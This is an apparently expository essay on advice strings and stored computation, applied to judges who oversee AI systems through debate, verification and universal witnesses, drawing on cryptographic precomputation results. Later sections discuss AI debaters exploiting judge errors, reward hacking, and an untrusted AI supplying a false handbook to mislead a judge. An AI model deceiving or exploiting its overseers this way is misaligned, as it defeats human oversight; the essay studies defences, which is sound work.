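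Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that no single transformer of finite precision can do arithmetic on inputs of every length, even with chain-of-thought, because its position encodings eventually repeat and very small attention weights round to zero. This theorem covers only tasks with infinitely many answers, so it does not apply directly to a judge who says yes or no. Another of their theorems, which does apply directly, implies that even with unlimited precision, changing one token affects the model's output scores less and less as the input grows. The model therefore cannot keep a fixed margin of confidence on questions such as whether a string contains an odd number of ones. Qiao and colleagues also tested small models on sums with 1 to 30 operations. GLM4.5-air got 72.9% right alone and 83.4% when it worked step by step with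 an external memory. A test limited to 30 operations measures reliability and cannot confirm a theorem about unlimited length.

A judge with fixed weights can still receive growing advice through its prompt. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) prove in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer can solve any problem in nonuniform TC0 when its input includes a description of the right circuit. It is therefore more natural to count a deployed model's weights as part of the program M, and to reserve a_n for reference material that its operators load before any question arrives.

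## Separating stored facts from stored computation

The reference material that operators give a judge might contain the results of toxicity experiments, a table of logarithms, or the answer to a puzzle that took a computer a month to solve. All of these can count as advice, since the definition requires only that the string be short enough and lead to the right answers. Missing advice is therefore not the same as missing knowledge, because useful advice need not record anything about the world, and a judge can lack knowledge without lacking advice.

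### Advice that records no facts

BPP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a program that tosses coins can, in polynomial time, answer every question correctly with probability at least two thirds. Leonard Adleman proved in 1978 that advice can replace the coins when the program errs in only one direction, and Charles Bennett and John Gill extended the result to all of BPP. The extended result, that BPP lies inside P/poly, is now called Adleman's theorem. Its proof generalises the primality example.

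1. Run the program t times with fresh coins and take the majority answer. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent trials, the majority is wrong with probability at most e^(-t/18).
2. Set t = 18n, so that the risk on each question of n bits is at most e^-n.
3. As with primality, the risks on all 2^n questions then add up to less than 1, here at most 2^n × e^-n, so at least one sequence of coin tosses is right every time and can serve as a_n.

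For n = 100, the program runs 1,800 times, and its risk of error on any one question is at most 3.7 × 10^-44. There are about 1.3 × 10^30 questions, so the risk of an error on at least one of them is at most 4.7 × 10^-14. If each run tosses 1,000 coins, the advice is 1.8 million bits long, whereas the truth table would have 2^100 bits.

The advice also contains little information, because at most one sequence in about 20 trillion fails. A judge could toss 1.8 million coins, write down the results and use them from then on with almost no risk. A judge without a_n lacks a source of random bits, and no fact about the questions would help it more than a coin would. Goldreich and Meir (2014) show in *Input-Oblivious Proof Systems and a Uniform Complexity Perspective on P/poly* that when the program never wrongly answers yes, the string can even come from a prover the judge does not trust.

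Advice can also hold the result of a long calculation. For example, the number of primes with at most n bits is a number of at most n bits. A judge who has it as a_n can settle any claim about that total without counting or debate. Obtaining this string requires no observation. Goldreich and Meir point out that the definition of P/poly does not limit the work that goes into producing the advice, or even require the advice to be computable.

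Halting bits, which record whether each program in a numbered list eventually stops, are an extreme case. A judge with the first 1,000 halting bits can look up whether any of the first 1,000 programs stops. The same answers can be computed from the number of these programs that stop, which is between 0 and 1,000 and so fits in 10 bits. A judge who knows this number can run all 1,000 programs in parallel until that many have stopped, and conclude that the rest will run forever. As the list gets longer, the time this takes grows faster than any computable function. The other 990 bits only save the judge this time, since the total already determines every answer.

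### How much time a stored string saves

Cryptographers have measured this exchange, because an attacker who expects to break many keys can do most of the work before seeing any of them. Their best-understood example is the discrete logarithm. A group is a set of N elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third. Suppose that the powers g, g^2, g^3 and so on of some element g run through the whole group. The discrete logarithm of an element x is the number d for which g^d = x. In a group of about 2^256 elements, computing x from d takes a few hundred steps, but recovering d from x is much harder. (A prover could simply supply d for the judge to check, so the example concerns a judge working alone.)

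A generic method uses only the group's combining rule, so it works in any group of the same size. In 1997 Victor Shoup proved that if N is prime and a generic method starts with no information about the group, T queries to the combining rule find d with probability at most T^2/N. Roughly, the method finds d only when two queries produce the same element in different ways, and T queries form about T^2/2 pairs. For N near 2^256, it needs about 2^128 queries. *The Discrete Logarithm Problem with Preprocessing* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Kogan, 2018) reports that the best attacks then known on standard elliptic-curve groups, which secure much internet traffic, were generic.

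A stored string reduces this computation. It comes from walks in which each step depends only on the current element, for example by moving from y to y × g^h, where h is a hash of y's label. Two walks that meet therefore stay together. Before x is known, an algorithm starts about N^(1/3) walks at known powers of g, follows each for about N^(1/3) steps, and stores the endpoints with their logarithms. Given x, it starts a new walk there. The earlier walks cover about N^(2/3) elements, so each new step has a chance of about N^(-1/3) of landing on one of them, and a meeting is likely within about N^(1/3) steps. The new walk then follows the old one to its stored endpoint g^e. If the exponents of the new walk's steps add up to s, then d = e - s modulo N.

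More generally, S bits of advice and T steps per question suffice when S × T^2 is about N, ignoring factors that grow like log N. Corrigan-Gibbs and Kogan (2017), in *The Discrete-Logarithm Problem with Preprocessing*, proved that no generic method can do better. The known methods assumed a truly random scrambling function until Rotem and Segev (2022), in *A Fully-Constructive Discrete-Logarithm Preprocessing Algorithm with an Optimal Time-Space Tradeoff*, removed the assumption. For a fixed chance of success and T well below the square root of N, the preprocessing takes at least about N/T steps.

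| Bits stored | Steps per question | Preprocessing steps |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 2^128 | None |
| 2^40 (137 gigabytes) | 2^108 | 2^148 |
| About 2^85 | About 2^85 | About 2^171 |
| 2^128 | 2^64 | 2^192 |

Halving the time per question takes four times as much storage. With 137 gigabytes, the judge works about a million times faster, but the preprocessing takes about a million times as much computation as solving one question from scratch, so it saves computation only after about a million questions. The table's third row worries theorists because, as Bernstein and Lange (2013) noted in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete*, standard definitions of security count only the time an attack takes to run. By those definitions, a 256-bit elliptic curve is breakable in about 2^86 steps instead of 2^128. They stressed that users have nothing to worry about, since finding the attack would take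 far more computation than any direct attack.

Bernstein and Lange also measured algorithms by hardware area multiplied by running time. A memory that holds 2^85 entries takes up a large area, which could instead be used to run many walks in parallel. By this measure, the stored table gives no benefit beyond small constant factors. A model of a judge that counts steps and advice bits separately, and treats lookups as free, may therefore overrate stored computation.

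Stored computation can still save time in practice. Aaronson's *NSA in P/poly* describes an attack by David Adrian and 13 colleagues on Diffie–Hellman key exchange, a way for two computers to agree on a secret key. The security of the exchange depends on the difficulty of computing discrete logarithms modulo a prime, and many servers use the same few primes. The attack isn't generic, and most of its computation depends only on the prime. For a 512-bit prime, the preprocessing took about a week on a few thousand processor cores and left 2.5 gigabytes of data. After that, each logarithm took about 90 seconds on 24 cores. The team estimated that a 1,024-bit prime would need 45 million core-years of preprocessing, followed by 30 days on one core for each logarithm. Aaronson compares the stored data, which consists only of the results of arithmetic, to an advice string in P/poly.

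The amount of storage needed to save a given amount of time varies a great deal between problems. The precomputed attacks of Bernstein and Lange reduced the exponent of the running time by a factor of 1.5 for elliptic curves but only 1.16 for RSA, a cryptosystem based on factoring. To invert a random function on N values, the best known method, due to Martin Hellman, needs T × S^2 to be about N^2, where T is the running time and S is the table size, so it saves nothing until the table has about as many entries as the square root of N. The theory is also weaker for this problem. *Non-Adaptive Cryptanalytic Time-Space Lower Bounds via a Shearer-like Inequality for Permutations* (Dinur, Keller and Marmor, 2025) reports that the best lower bound is only that S × T is at least about N, far from what Hellman's method achieves.

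The saving also depends on how the judge works. Dinur and colleagues studied generic methods for discrete logarithms that choose all their queries before receiving x. Each query combines a power of x with a power of g, and the choice of exponents may depend on the advice. With S bits of advice and T queries, such a method succeeds with probability at most 3T^2/N + 2.8ST/N. When S and T are both 2^86, that is at most about 3 in 10^25, whereas the walks succeed in more than a fifth of attempts. If we interpret the theorem as a statement about judges, a judge who follows a fixed checklist may gain nothing from stored results that would be very useful to a judge who lets each check depend on the result of the previous one.

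### Measured tables and calculated tables

Shoup's model of a generic method gives every element of the group a random label, which the method can learn only by querying an oracle. The running time T is the number of queries. The proof by Corrigan-Gibbs and Kogan uses the fact that nobody can compress a random table. If the advice length S and the running time T were both too small, we could describe the whole table of labels in fewer bits than it contains by recording the advice and the answers to the method's queries, and leaving out the logarithms that the method finds by itself.

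The argument holds wherever the labels come from. They could be the results of laboratory tests, in which case T would count experiments and the advice would summarise earlier ones. On a real elliptic curve, anyone can compute the labels from the curve's equation, so the advice string that serves as a summary of observations in the theorem is a stored calculation in practice.

P/poly also does not distinguish stored facts from stored computation, since its definition refers only to a list of correct answers. Suppose the registry of 2^20 compounds has a toxicity table with no pattern, and a second table of the same size shows which of the first 2^20 computer programs stop within 2^100 steps. Filling in the first table requires animals and laboratories, while the second requires only a very long computation. Yet each table is a function from 20-bit codes to yes or no, and the formalism describes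 a judge who lacks the first in the same way as a judge who lacks the second.

A judge can also lack knowledge without lacking advice. The first pharmacist had never heard of the side effect, but this makes no difference to P/poly, because a single program can contain that fact. Someone who has never seen that 43 × 37 = 1591 also lacks a piece of knowledge, but a program can compute it quickly. Two pharmacists may also give identical verdicts although one understands why a drug disturbs the heart's rhythm and the other only has a list of patients who should avoid it. The formalism cannot represent this difference, because only the verdicts that follow from an advice string count in it.

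Advice and running time are different resources, but the distinction between them does not match the distinction between facts and reasoning. We therefore cannot conclude from an evaluator's lack of advice that it lacks knowledge, or the reverse.

### Searches that advice cannot replace

The main evidence that advice cannot store enough computation to spare the judge every hard search is the Karp–Lipton theorem. It states that if every problem in NP could be solved in polynomial time with polynomial-length advice, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level, which means that two alternating quantifiers could express everything that any fixed number of them can.

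The proof can be illustrated by the question of whether, for every complication y that a patient might develop, there is a treatment z that avoids all the dangerous interactions in some list. If advice makes satisfiability easy, then for each length some polynomial-size circuit C can find a suitable z whenever one exists, by settling one bit at a time. Goldreich and Meir call C a witness-finding circuit. The question is therefore equivalent to whether there is a polynomial-size circuit C such that, for every y, the treatment C(y) works. A bad circuit cannot cause a false "yes", because the second condition tests the treatment it proposes. The question now begins with "there is" instead of "for every", so it can merge with a "there is" in front of it. Repeating this step reduces longer chains of conditions to two.

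Unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, no list of polynomial-length strings lets a polynomial-time judge solve every satisfiability problem, whether the strings hold facts, lucky coin tosses or the results of a thousand years of computation. This gives some support to the picture of the second pharmacist, who still has trouble however much we tell them in advance. As of December 2026, there is no publicly known proof that NP lies outside P/poly or that the hierarchy collapses, so the conclusion is still conditional.

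The theorem also implies less about a judge than it may seem to, because it concerns the hardest formulas as n grows without limit. Advice could still handle nearly all the cases a judge will ever meet. For example, with twenty medicines, the pharmacist may need only a table of dangerous pairs.

### Would time alone recover the string?

We can separate facts from calculations by asking whether a judge with unlimited time but no new data could reconstruct the missing string. Kolmogorov complexity makes part of this question precise. The complexity K(s) of a string s is the length of the shortest program that prints s and stops. Changing the programming language changes K(s) by at most a constant that does not depend on s. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, while a string recording a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has complexity close to a million bits.

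K does not account for how long the program runs. Its time-bounded form, K^t(s), is the length of the shortest program that prints s within t steps. If K(s) is small and K^t(s) is large, a few bits are enough to determine s, but no program that short can print s within t steps. *Computational Depth*, by Antunes, Fortnow and colleagues, uses differences of this kind to measure the "nonrandom" or useful information in a string. It opens with a remark by Leonid Levin: "Torturing an uninformed witness cannot give information about the crime." More thinking time would help a judge who lacks the result of a calculation, but not one who lacks a measurement.

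Here are the two measures for four strings, with t set to the time the judge has available.

| String | K | K^t | What a judge without it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A toxicity table with no pattern | About its full length | About its full length | Measurements |
| A table of which programs stop within 2^100 steps | Short | Probably much longer | Time |
| A table of which 20-bit numbers are prime | Short | Short | Nothing important |
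| A typical lucky string from Adleman's theorem | About its full length | About its full length | Random bits |

The last row shows a weakness in the test. A typical lucky string is as incompressible as the toxicity table, so it looks like data by these measures, even though almost any other string would also have worked. A better measure is the length of the shortest program that prints some string that works as a_n. For the problems in Adleman's theorem, a short program can test all possible strings in order on all 2^n questions and print the first that never fails. This takes far too long to be practical, but the program needs no information beyond n.

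The same search works for every problem in P/poly that some program can solve without advice, however slowly, because that program supplies the correct answers for the test. As n grows without limit, unlimited computing time can therefore replace the advice for every problem except those that no program can solve without it. For a single registry at a fixed n, the size of the recovery program helps show how much of the registry is stored computation and how much is data. For a table of a million entries, a minimum size of a few hundred bits suggests that the table stores computation, while several hundred thousand bits suggests that most of it is data.

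### Logical depth

The physicist Charles Bennett, who helped extend Adleman's theorem, also proposed a measure of the work that has gone into a string. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), Bennett calls a string d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that prints it in fewer than d steps could be shortened by at least s bits. He treats the shortest program as the most plausible explanation of the string, and its running time as the length of the most plausible history. A deep string therefore contains evidence of a long calculation. Random strings are shallow because the quickest way to print one is to copy it out, and very regular strings are also shallow.

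Halting bits are deep, but the same answers can also be stored in a shallow form. Chaitin's omega is the probability that a randomly chosen program will halt, and its binary digits encode the halting bits exponentially more compactly, somewhat as the 10-bit total encoded which of the 1,000 programs halt. Bennett notes that omega is shallow because it is so slow to use, and that it is even algorithmically random. Depth is therefore a sign of computation that someone has already done and stored in a usable form. This suits our purpose, because a judge with an hour could use the halting bits but not omega.

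Bennett also describes a slow growth law, under which a fast deterministic process cannot turn shallow strings into deep ones. If we apply this law to judges, a judge who starts with shallow reference material cannot quickly produce deep advice from it, so someone else must have spent the time computing that advice.

Which strings count as deep depends on the time limit. *Relativized depth* (2021) defines an infinite sequence as deep if the gap between K^t and K grows without limit along it for every computable time limit t. The halting problem is deep by this definition, but every sequence that a program can print is shallow, however slow the program, because t can be as large as that program requires. This definition is too lenient for a judge with an hour. In *Feasible Depth*, Doty and Moser (2007) developed a polynomial-time version, which classifies an exponential-time analogue of the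 halting problem as deep. Their version fits a polynomial-time judge better because it counts long but finite calculations as something the judge lacks.

Depth also helps to explain when search is hard. *Low-Depth Witnesses are Easy to Find* (Antunes, Fortnow and colleagues, 2006) shows how to find a satisfying setting for any formula that has at least one of logarithmic depth. A talk abstract, *Computational Depth*, states that a program runs in polynomial time on average, over every reasonable distribution of questions, if and only if its running time on each question is at most exponential in that question's depth. Such a program would take only polynomial time on questions of logarithmic depth, so the hard cases behind the Karp–Lipton theorem may be rare in a pharmacy. But a prover who picks the cases and has computing power to spare could still produce hard ones on purpose.

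According to the same abstract, a problem has small circuits if a program can solve it without help and a polynomial-time program can solve it by querying a shallow set. This extends the earlier result that an oracle with few entries is no stronger than advice. The oracle may now have very many entries, provided they are shallow, as random ones are.

### What the judge already has

None of these measures can classify a string by itself, because whether the string supplies missing data or missing computation also depends on what the judge has already seen. Suppose a generator expands a secret 128-bit seed into a million bits that look random, and the judge must answer questions about the later ones. The seed would be ideal advice. If the judge has seen none of the output, no amount of computation can reveal the seed, so the judge lacks 128 bits of data. If the judge has seen the first 1,000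 bits, almost certainly only one seed could have produced them, and a judge with unlimited time could find it by trying all 2^128 seeds. The judge then lacks only computation, even though the advice is the same string.

Bennett calls a string y deep relative to x if every near-shortest program that computes y from x runs slowly. Both strings can be shallow on their own, as the seed and the output are here. For a judge, x should include all the observations, textbooks and case files already available. A drug's toxicity might follow from known chemistry through a simulation too long for anyone to run. Then even a table of measured side effects stores computation relative to what pharmacologists already know. If the outcome also depends on some fact about the human liver that nobody has measured, part of the table is data.

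*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), a machine learning paper, objects that Kolmogorov complexity and Shannon information both assume an observer with unlimited computing power, so they miss what an ordinary learner can gain by computing on data it already has. It proposes a measure called epiplexity, which captures the structure a bounded observer can learn from data and excludes whatever looks random to that observer, including the output of pseudorandom generators. Epiplexity may be a good way to estimate how much a model acting as judge could learn from reference material. It is less useful for separating stored facts from stored computation, because a bounded observer cannot distinguish true coin tosses from the output of a generator with a hidden seed. Distinguishing them requires a measure that allows unlimited time.

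We also can't calculate these quantities for real advice. No program can compute K in general. Bennett points out that proving a string deep takes exponential effort and that no one can prove a string shallow. For a single fact about a drug, perhaps 100 bits long, the choice of programming language could affect the result more than the fact does. The tests are most useful for asking systematically where a string came from.

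For an actual judge, the modeller can usually answer that question from records. For example, if researchers found some of the pairs in the table of dangerous pairs among 2,000 drugs through clinical trials, and a computer derived the rest from known enzyme data, the modeller can count the two parts separately. With a faster computer or an extra month, the judge might be able to do without the derived part, but would still need the trial results, or someone who has them, for the other pairs.

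## Asking whether anyone has the advice, and whether it is true

P/poly requires only that a good advice string exist for each input length. Nobody has to know the string, and when the advice encodes answers to the halting problem, no program could produce it for every length. An overseer needs advice that somebody can give to the judge, so a theorem about judges with polynomial advice may not apply to any judge that anyone could appoint.

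Cryptographers met this problem when reasoning about attackers. A hash function turns a string of any length into a string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for SHA-256. A collision is a pair of different strings with the same output. Many security systems rely on attackers being unable to find collisions, but collisions must exist. For SHA-256, there are 2^257 strings of 257 bits and only 2^256 possible outputs, so some pair of these strings collides. A program that contains such a pair and prints it need only be slightly longer than 514 bits. Rogaway (2007) points out in *Formalizing Human Ignorance* that people who call a hash function collision-resistant mean that nobody knows such a program, which seems to be a statement about people rather than mathematics.

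The traditional solution is to define a family of hash functions and pick one at random with a public key. A short program cannot contain a collision for every key. Rogaway objects that this doesn't match practice, since the American standards agency NIST published SHA-1 as a single function and never indicated that it was drawn from a family. Another solution is to let the output length n vary and consider only uniform attackers. One fixed program cannot contain collisions for infinitely many output lengths, so the definition makes sense again, but it no longer applies to SHA-256 by itself.

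### Theorems that hand over an algorithm

Rogaway's solution is to change how theorems are stated. Consider a signature scheme that can sign only n-bit strings. To sign a longer document, the user first hashes it and then signs the hash. We can state the security of this method in three ways:

- Existential: if there is an effective attack on the method, there is an effective program that finds collisions in H.
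- Code-constructive: if you know an effective attack, you also know an effective program that finds collisions.
- Black-box: if you can run an effective attack, even without knowing how it works, you can find collisions.

The existential version is empty, because a program that prints a collision exists anyway. The other two have content because the theorem comes with an explicit reduction, an algorithm that turns the attack into a collision finder. (All three leave out the possibility that the attacker breaks the original scheme, which the full theorem includes.)

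The reduction runs the attacker, signs the documents it asks for and records their hashes. Suppose the attacker then forges a signature on a new document. If the new document has the same hash as an earlier one, the two documents form a collision. Otherwise the attacker has forged a signature on a new n-bit string, which breaks the original scheme. Hence

P(collision found) + P(original scheme broken) ≥ P(forgery),

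and the reduction takes little more time than the attack. If nobody can yet find collisions or break the original scheme, nobody can yet forge signatures.

We can put an oversight guarantee in the same form, although this is an interpretation and not a theorem of Rogaway's. Suppose a judge approves a prescription for twenty medicines after looking up all 190 pairs in the table of dangerous pairs, and suppose that harm only ever comes from pairs. A table covering 1,999,000 pairs probably contains a mistake somewhere. It would be useless to prove that if an AI system can get a harmful prescription approved, then some program prints a mistake in the table, since such a program exists whenever there is a mistake. An explicit version is more informative:

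*Let C be the algorithm that runs the AI system and, if the judge approves its prescription, prints the 190 pairs. C prints a dangerous pair that the table lists as safe with at least the probability that the AI system gets a harmful prescription approved.*

To mislead this judge, the AI system must in effect find a mistake in the table, and C narrows the mistake down to 190 entries. The black-box form suits AI because operators can run a model without understanding its weights. But Rogaway's reassurance depends on nobody knowing a collision. Cryptographers have searched for SHA-256 collisions for years without finding one, whereas an AI system that knows more pharmacology than the judge may already know many mistakes in the table.

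Bernstein and Lange point out that Rogaway's theorems refer to algorithms "explicitly given in the proof" without defining the phrase. A proof could go through every pair of 257-bit strings and, in the case where that pair collides, let C be the program that prints it. One case must apply, and its C appears word for word in the proof, so this absurdly long argument would "prove" the security of a worthless signature scheme. Limiting the proof's length does not help, because a short proof that gives only the right pair also exists. Putting the algorithm in the theorem itself, as with C above, is safer, but Bernstein and Lange think this is too rigid for many standard proofs, such as those that build a series of intermediate attacks whose number depends on the original attack.

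### The dispute over attackers with advice

Most theoretical cryptographers allow attackers any advice string that exists, usually out of caution, since a system that withstands all such attackers also withstands the real ones. Mihir Bellare, a leading advocate of practice-oriented proofs, adds that this choice is unavoidable once we fix the key length and limit attackers by their number of steps. There is then a single function to attack, and the programs that run within the limit include some containing strings that nobody could find.

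One of these programs, an attack on the standard cipher AES, probably exists, but no known method could find it in practice. The attacker tries to tell AES with a secret 128-bit key from a random scrambling of its inputs. The attacker takes the outputs for two fixed inputs, appends a string s and hashes the result to a single bit. Bernstein and Lange estimate that a given 192-bit s has about a 2^-189 chance of giving this attack an advantage of 2^-61. That advantage is tiny, but it is 2^67 times the chance of guessing the key in one try. There are 2^192 possible strings, so about eight of them should work. The best known methods for finding one would search about 2^189 strings and compute 2^128 hashes for each.

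Koblitz and Menezes (2013), in *Another look at non-uniformity*, call the nonuniform model "unnatural and undesirable" for practical security proofs. Such a proof usually shows that a system is secure if some problem is hard. If attackers may have advice, the conclusion is stronger, but so is the assumption, because the problem must be hard even for someone with the best possible advice string. Neither version of the theorem implies the other. Koblitz and Menezes also argue, in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (2019), that it is unclear how anyone could test the stronger assumption, since real algorithms do not come with advice strings that are exponentially hard to find.

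Koblitz and Menezes's main example is Bellare's 2006 proof for NMAC, a way of tagging messages so that the recipient can detect tampering. The proof uses a pair of messages that maximises a certain probability, and nobody knows how to find this pair. Bellare assumed that guessing the key was the best attack on the underlying function and concluded that NMAC was secure up to about 2^44 queries with the hash function MD5 and 2^60 with SHA-1. Koblitz and Menezes object that a proof that uses a string nobody knows how to find must also count attacks that use such a string. For example, an attacker could query the input for which the fifth output bit is most often 1. Once these attacks are included, the proof guarantees security up to at most 2^22 queries with MD5 and 2^30 with SHA-1. The lower figures weaken the proof's guarantee but do not show that anyone can break NMAC.

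Bernstein and Lange agree that the standard definitions are wrong, but reject the argument from caution for a different reason. They consider DSA, a signature standard whose users choose two sizes, commonly 3,072 and 256 bits. Someone who ignores the work of precomputation will worry about the 256-bit size, raise it to about 330 bits and, to keep the amount of computation the same, cut the other to about 2,705. This improves security if precomputation is ignored, but real attackers have to do the precomputation, and against them the user has lost several bits of security.

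They would count only attacks that a small program can print using limited computing resources, a condition they call constructivity. They prefer this to a return to uniform attackers because people use AES itself, not an infinite family of ciphers. The program must be small because otherwise it could contain the attack. Constructivity also gives a plausible definition of collision resistance for a single hash function if its output is long enough, perhaps a megabyte, because a small program is too small to contain a collision. The definition does not yet work for 512-bit outputs.

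In cryptography, the attacker receives the advice, so counting strings that nobody has is cautious because it exaggerates the danger. When the judge receives the advice instead, caution argues against counting such strings, since doing so exaggerates the safety. It seems better to require that the advice be constructible. We could credit the judge with a_n only if a small program can print it within a stated budget from the available data, such as clinical trial results.

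### An AI system with advice of its own

The AI system being judged also has stored knowledge, and here caution is a good reason to assume it has whatever advice would help it most. For many proof systems, this assumption makes no difference. For example, a judge who checks NP witnesses rejects every string when the correct answer is no, whatever the prover knew beforehand. The prover's advice does matter for arguments, which are proof systems that are sound only against provers with limited resources.

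Many arguments rely on hash functions, and a prover whose advice contains a collision may be able to cheat. The judge can prevent this by choosing a random key after the advice is fixed. A model with 128 billion bits of weights has room for collisions for about 250 million keys, a negligible share of the 2^256 possible keys. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) uses a keyed family to build an argument for claims that a program accepts some witness within t steps. It assumes that collisions are hard to find even for someone who can query an outside oracle. If the prover may have advice, this assumption must also hold against attackers with advice. The argument is zero-knowledge, meaning that the judge learns only that the claim is true. A prover without a valid witness may pass a single run with probability up to about 3/4, but 100 runs in succession would reduce this to about 3 in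 10 trillion.

*Multi-collision Resistance* (Bitansky, Kalai and Paneth, 2018) makes a weaker assumption about a hash function without a key. It allows a prover's advice to contain colliding strings, but assumes that the prover can't find many more of them than the advice has room for. This is enough for a three-message zero-knowledge argument that is sound against any polynomial-size prover with advice. Another three-message protocol, which Bitansky helped to design, is sound only against uniform provers, but its guarantee comes with an explicit reduction of the kind Rogaway recommends.

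The closest match to a trained model is the prover in *List-Decoding of Linear Functions and Analysis of a Two-Round Zero-Knowledge Argument*, by Dwork, Shaltiel and colleagues. This prover can compute for any length of time beforehand, but can carry only a limited number of bits into the conversation. Similarly, developers can train a model for months, but the model then answers questions with a fixed set of weights.

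In Dwork and colleagues' protocol, everyone knows in advance a random linear function f, which is a table of ℓ × ℓ bits that turns one ℓ-bit string into another. The judge sends a random string x. The prover must then show that it has either a witness for its claim or an encryption of f(x), without revealing which. An honest prover uses the witness, but a cheating prover has none and needs f(x), and it cannot prepare for every x without storing nearly the whole table. If ℓ is 1,000, for example, a prover that stores 990 of the 1,000 columns can compute f(x) only when the ten bits of x for the missing columns are all 0, or about once in 1,024 attempts. Dwork and colleagues prove that no other way of using the same amount of memory does much better, even with unlimited running time.

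For a model with 128 billion bits of weights, ℓ would have to be about 360,000, and the table would take up 16 gigabytes. The judge needs the table to check the prover's message, so this protocol suits a computer better than a human. The operators would also have to keep the model away from any other copy of the table. The approach therefore works only if the judge can consult more stored data during the conversation than the AI system can, which is the opposite of what most people expect of advanced AI.

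### When the advice is false

Advice that somebody has may still be wrong. The definition of P/poly guarantees correct answers only with a_n, not with a string that differs from it in even a single bit. The harm from a wrong bit depends on its position. Suppose the judge of the toxicity registry searches its sorted list of 500 exceptions by starting in the middle, at compound 500,000. If the last bit of that entry is wrong, the judge gives wrong answers for two compounds. If the first bit is wrong, the entry becomes 1,024,288, and the judge looks in the lower half of the list for nearly every compound that belongs in the upper half. If the exceptions are evenly spread, it misses about 240 of them.

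An error-correcting code adds redundant bits so that a reader can detect and repair damage. It would fix a copying mistake of this kind but not a false belief that was already in the list when somebody encoded it.

A modeller can instead require the judge to be right only on average, like the human oracle that errs on at most a fraction ε of questions. Debaters could then steer disputes towards the errors, and training may encourage this. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when people train AI agents to produce research that reviewers approve, the remaining mistakes concentrate where reviewers are least likely to catch them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) likewise expects debaters to learn to exploit the judge by default unless the designers restrict them. The modeller should therefore average over the questions that trained systems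 bring to the judge. UK AISI notes that operators can find this distribution by watching the trained debaters.

UK AISI also proposes a debate that tolerates errors in unknown places among the human's answers. Alice defends a claim, Bob attacks it, and a human oracle answers the questions that the dispute depends on. Bob may choose any set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of the distribution and change the human's answers to them however he likes. With perfect play, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that survives any such set of errors.

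The registry example shows the limits of this rule. With ε = 0.001 and all compounds weighted equally, Bob can rewrite 1,048 answers. Suppose Alice claims that most compounds with the seventh feature are toxic, and 60% of those 524,288 compounds are. Bob would have to change more than 52,000 answers to reverse the majority, so Alice's claim is safe. But if she claims that one particular compound is toxic and can only point to its entry, Bob can rewrite that entry and win. A commenter on the post raised a similar objection about halting, where the answers that bear on one program are a tiny fraction of all the answers. A judge who tolerates errors in this way can support claims that rest on many separate facts, but not a claim that rests on a single lookup, which a pharmacist often needs.

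The protocol is also hard to carry out. Bob's set is too large to write down, so UK AISI suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, and asking Cliff about each question in turn. The judge can sample questions to check that Cliff doesn't reject too many. But Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance, a problem the post leaves open. UK AISI also suggests increasing ε until the system stops making useful progress, then reducing it slightly. This finds the largest error rate the system can guard against without stalling, but gives no evidence that people err less often than that.

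A third option is a panel of judges, which in theory can be very effective. Suppose each judge has a separate handbook that is wrong about a random 0.1% of the compounds. A single judge is then wrong about roughly 1,049 of them. With three judges, the majority is wrong about only three compounds on average, and with five, there is about a 1% chance that the majority is wrong about any compound at all. So even a prover who knows all five handbooks and picks the question usually can't find one that the majority gets wrong.

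All of this depends on the errors being independent. If all the judges learned from a textbook with the same mistake, they all give the same wrong answer, however many there are. Repeated runs reduce errors due to coin tosses, as in Adleman's theorem, but every run of one model uses the same advice. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a theoretical argument by Voudouris, Witte and Akata that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce the risk. In the paper's own experiments, larger panels did not help when the judges were copies of one model and most had the same false belief. An operator who wants a panel to correct false advice therefore needs judges who learned from different sources.

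## Letting an untrusted AI supply the missing knowledge

A judge who lacks the right advice string could ask an AI system for it. For example, a hospital might let the system that proposes prescriptions also write the handbook that pharmacists use to check them. In the definition of P/poly, a_n is correct by assumption, but a handbook written by the system under review may be wrong, so the judge must check the advice before relying on it.

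Goldreich and Meir consider two restrictions on advice. If a polynomial-time program must be able to compute the advice string, the class shrinks to P, as it did for circuits, and the judge does not need the AI. If the judge only has to verify the string, the class retains much more of P/poly. The results below come from the theory of proof systems, and treating the prover as an AI that writes a handbook is an interpretation.

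### One string that proves every "yes"

An ordinary witness supports the answer to one question. Lance Fortnow, Rahul Santhanam and Ryan Williams defined a class in 2009 in which a single string has to serve all questions of the same length. A problem is in ONP, short for oblivious NP, if there is a polynomial-time program V such that:

- for every n, there is a string w_n of polynomial length for which V(x, w_n) = 1 whenever x has n bits and the correct answer is yes;
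- if the correct answer to x is no, then V(x, w) = 0 for every string w.

Goldreich and Meir call w_n a universal witness. Suppose the judge must say whether a 32-bit number is composite, and the AI supplies bases for the Miller–Rabin test. An honest AI would again send 2, 7 and 61. If the AI sends only 2, the judge will miss the composite 2,047 (23 × 89), which passes the test for base 2. But no list of bases can make the judge call a prime composite.

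A false handbook can therefore change a correct "yes" to a "no", but not the reverse. An overseer should phrase the question so that a wrong "yes" would do more harm than a wrong "no", for example by asking whether a prescription is safe. A dishonest AI could then get safe prescriptions rejected, but could not get an unsafe one approved.

Some universal witnesses are collections of ordinary ones. If only polynomially many questions of each length have the answer yes, the AI can send a witness for each, and the judge looks for one that works. Gajulapalli, Li and Volkovich (2025), in *Oblivious Complexity Classes Revisited*, give the example of colouring an n-by-m grid with c colours so that no square has all four corners the same colour. They write each of the three numbers as a string of ones, with zeros as separators, so only 136 questions have 20 bits. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method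 for this problem, even with coin tosses. An AI could send a list with a colouring for every grid that has one. If a grid is missing from the list, either no colouring exists or the AI left it out, and the judge can't tell which.

If trusted advice suffices for all of NP, so does advice that must be checked, because ONP = NP if and only if P/poly contains NP. The forward direction is immediate, since a universal witness can serve as trusted advice and ONP therefore lies inside P/poly. The converse uses the witness-finding circuits from the proof of the Karp–Lipton theorem.

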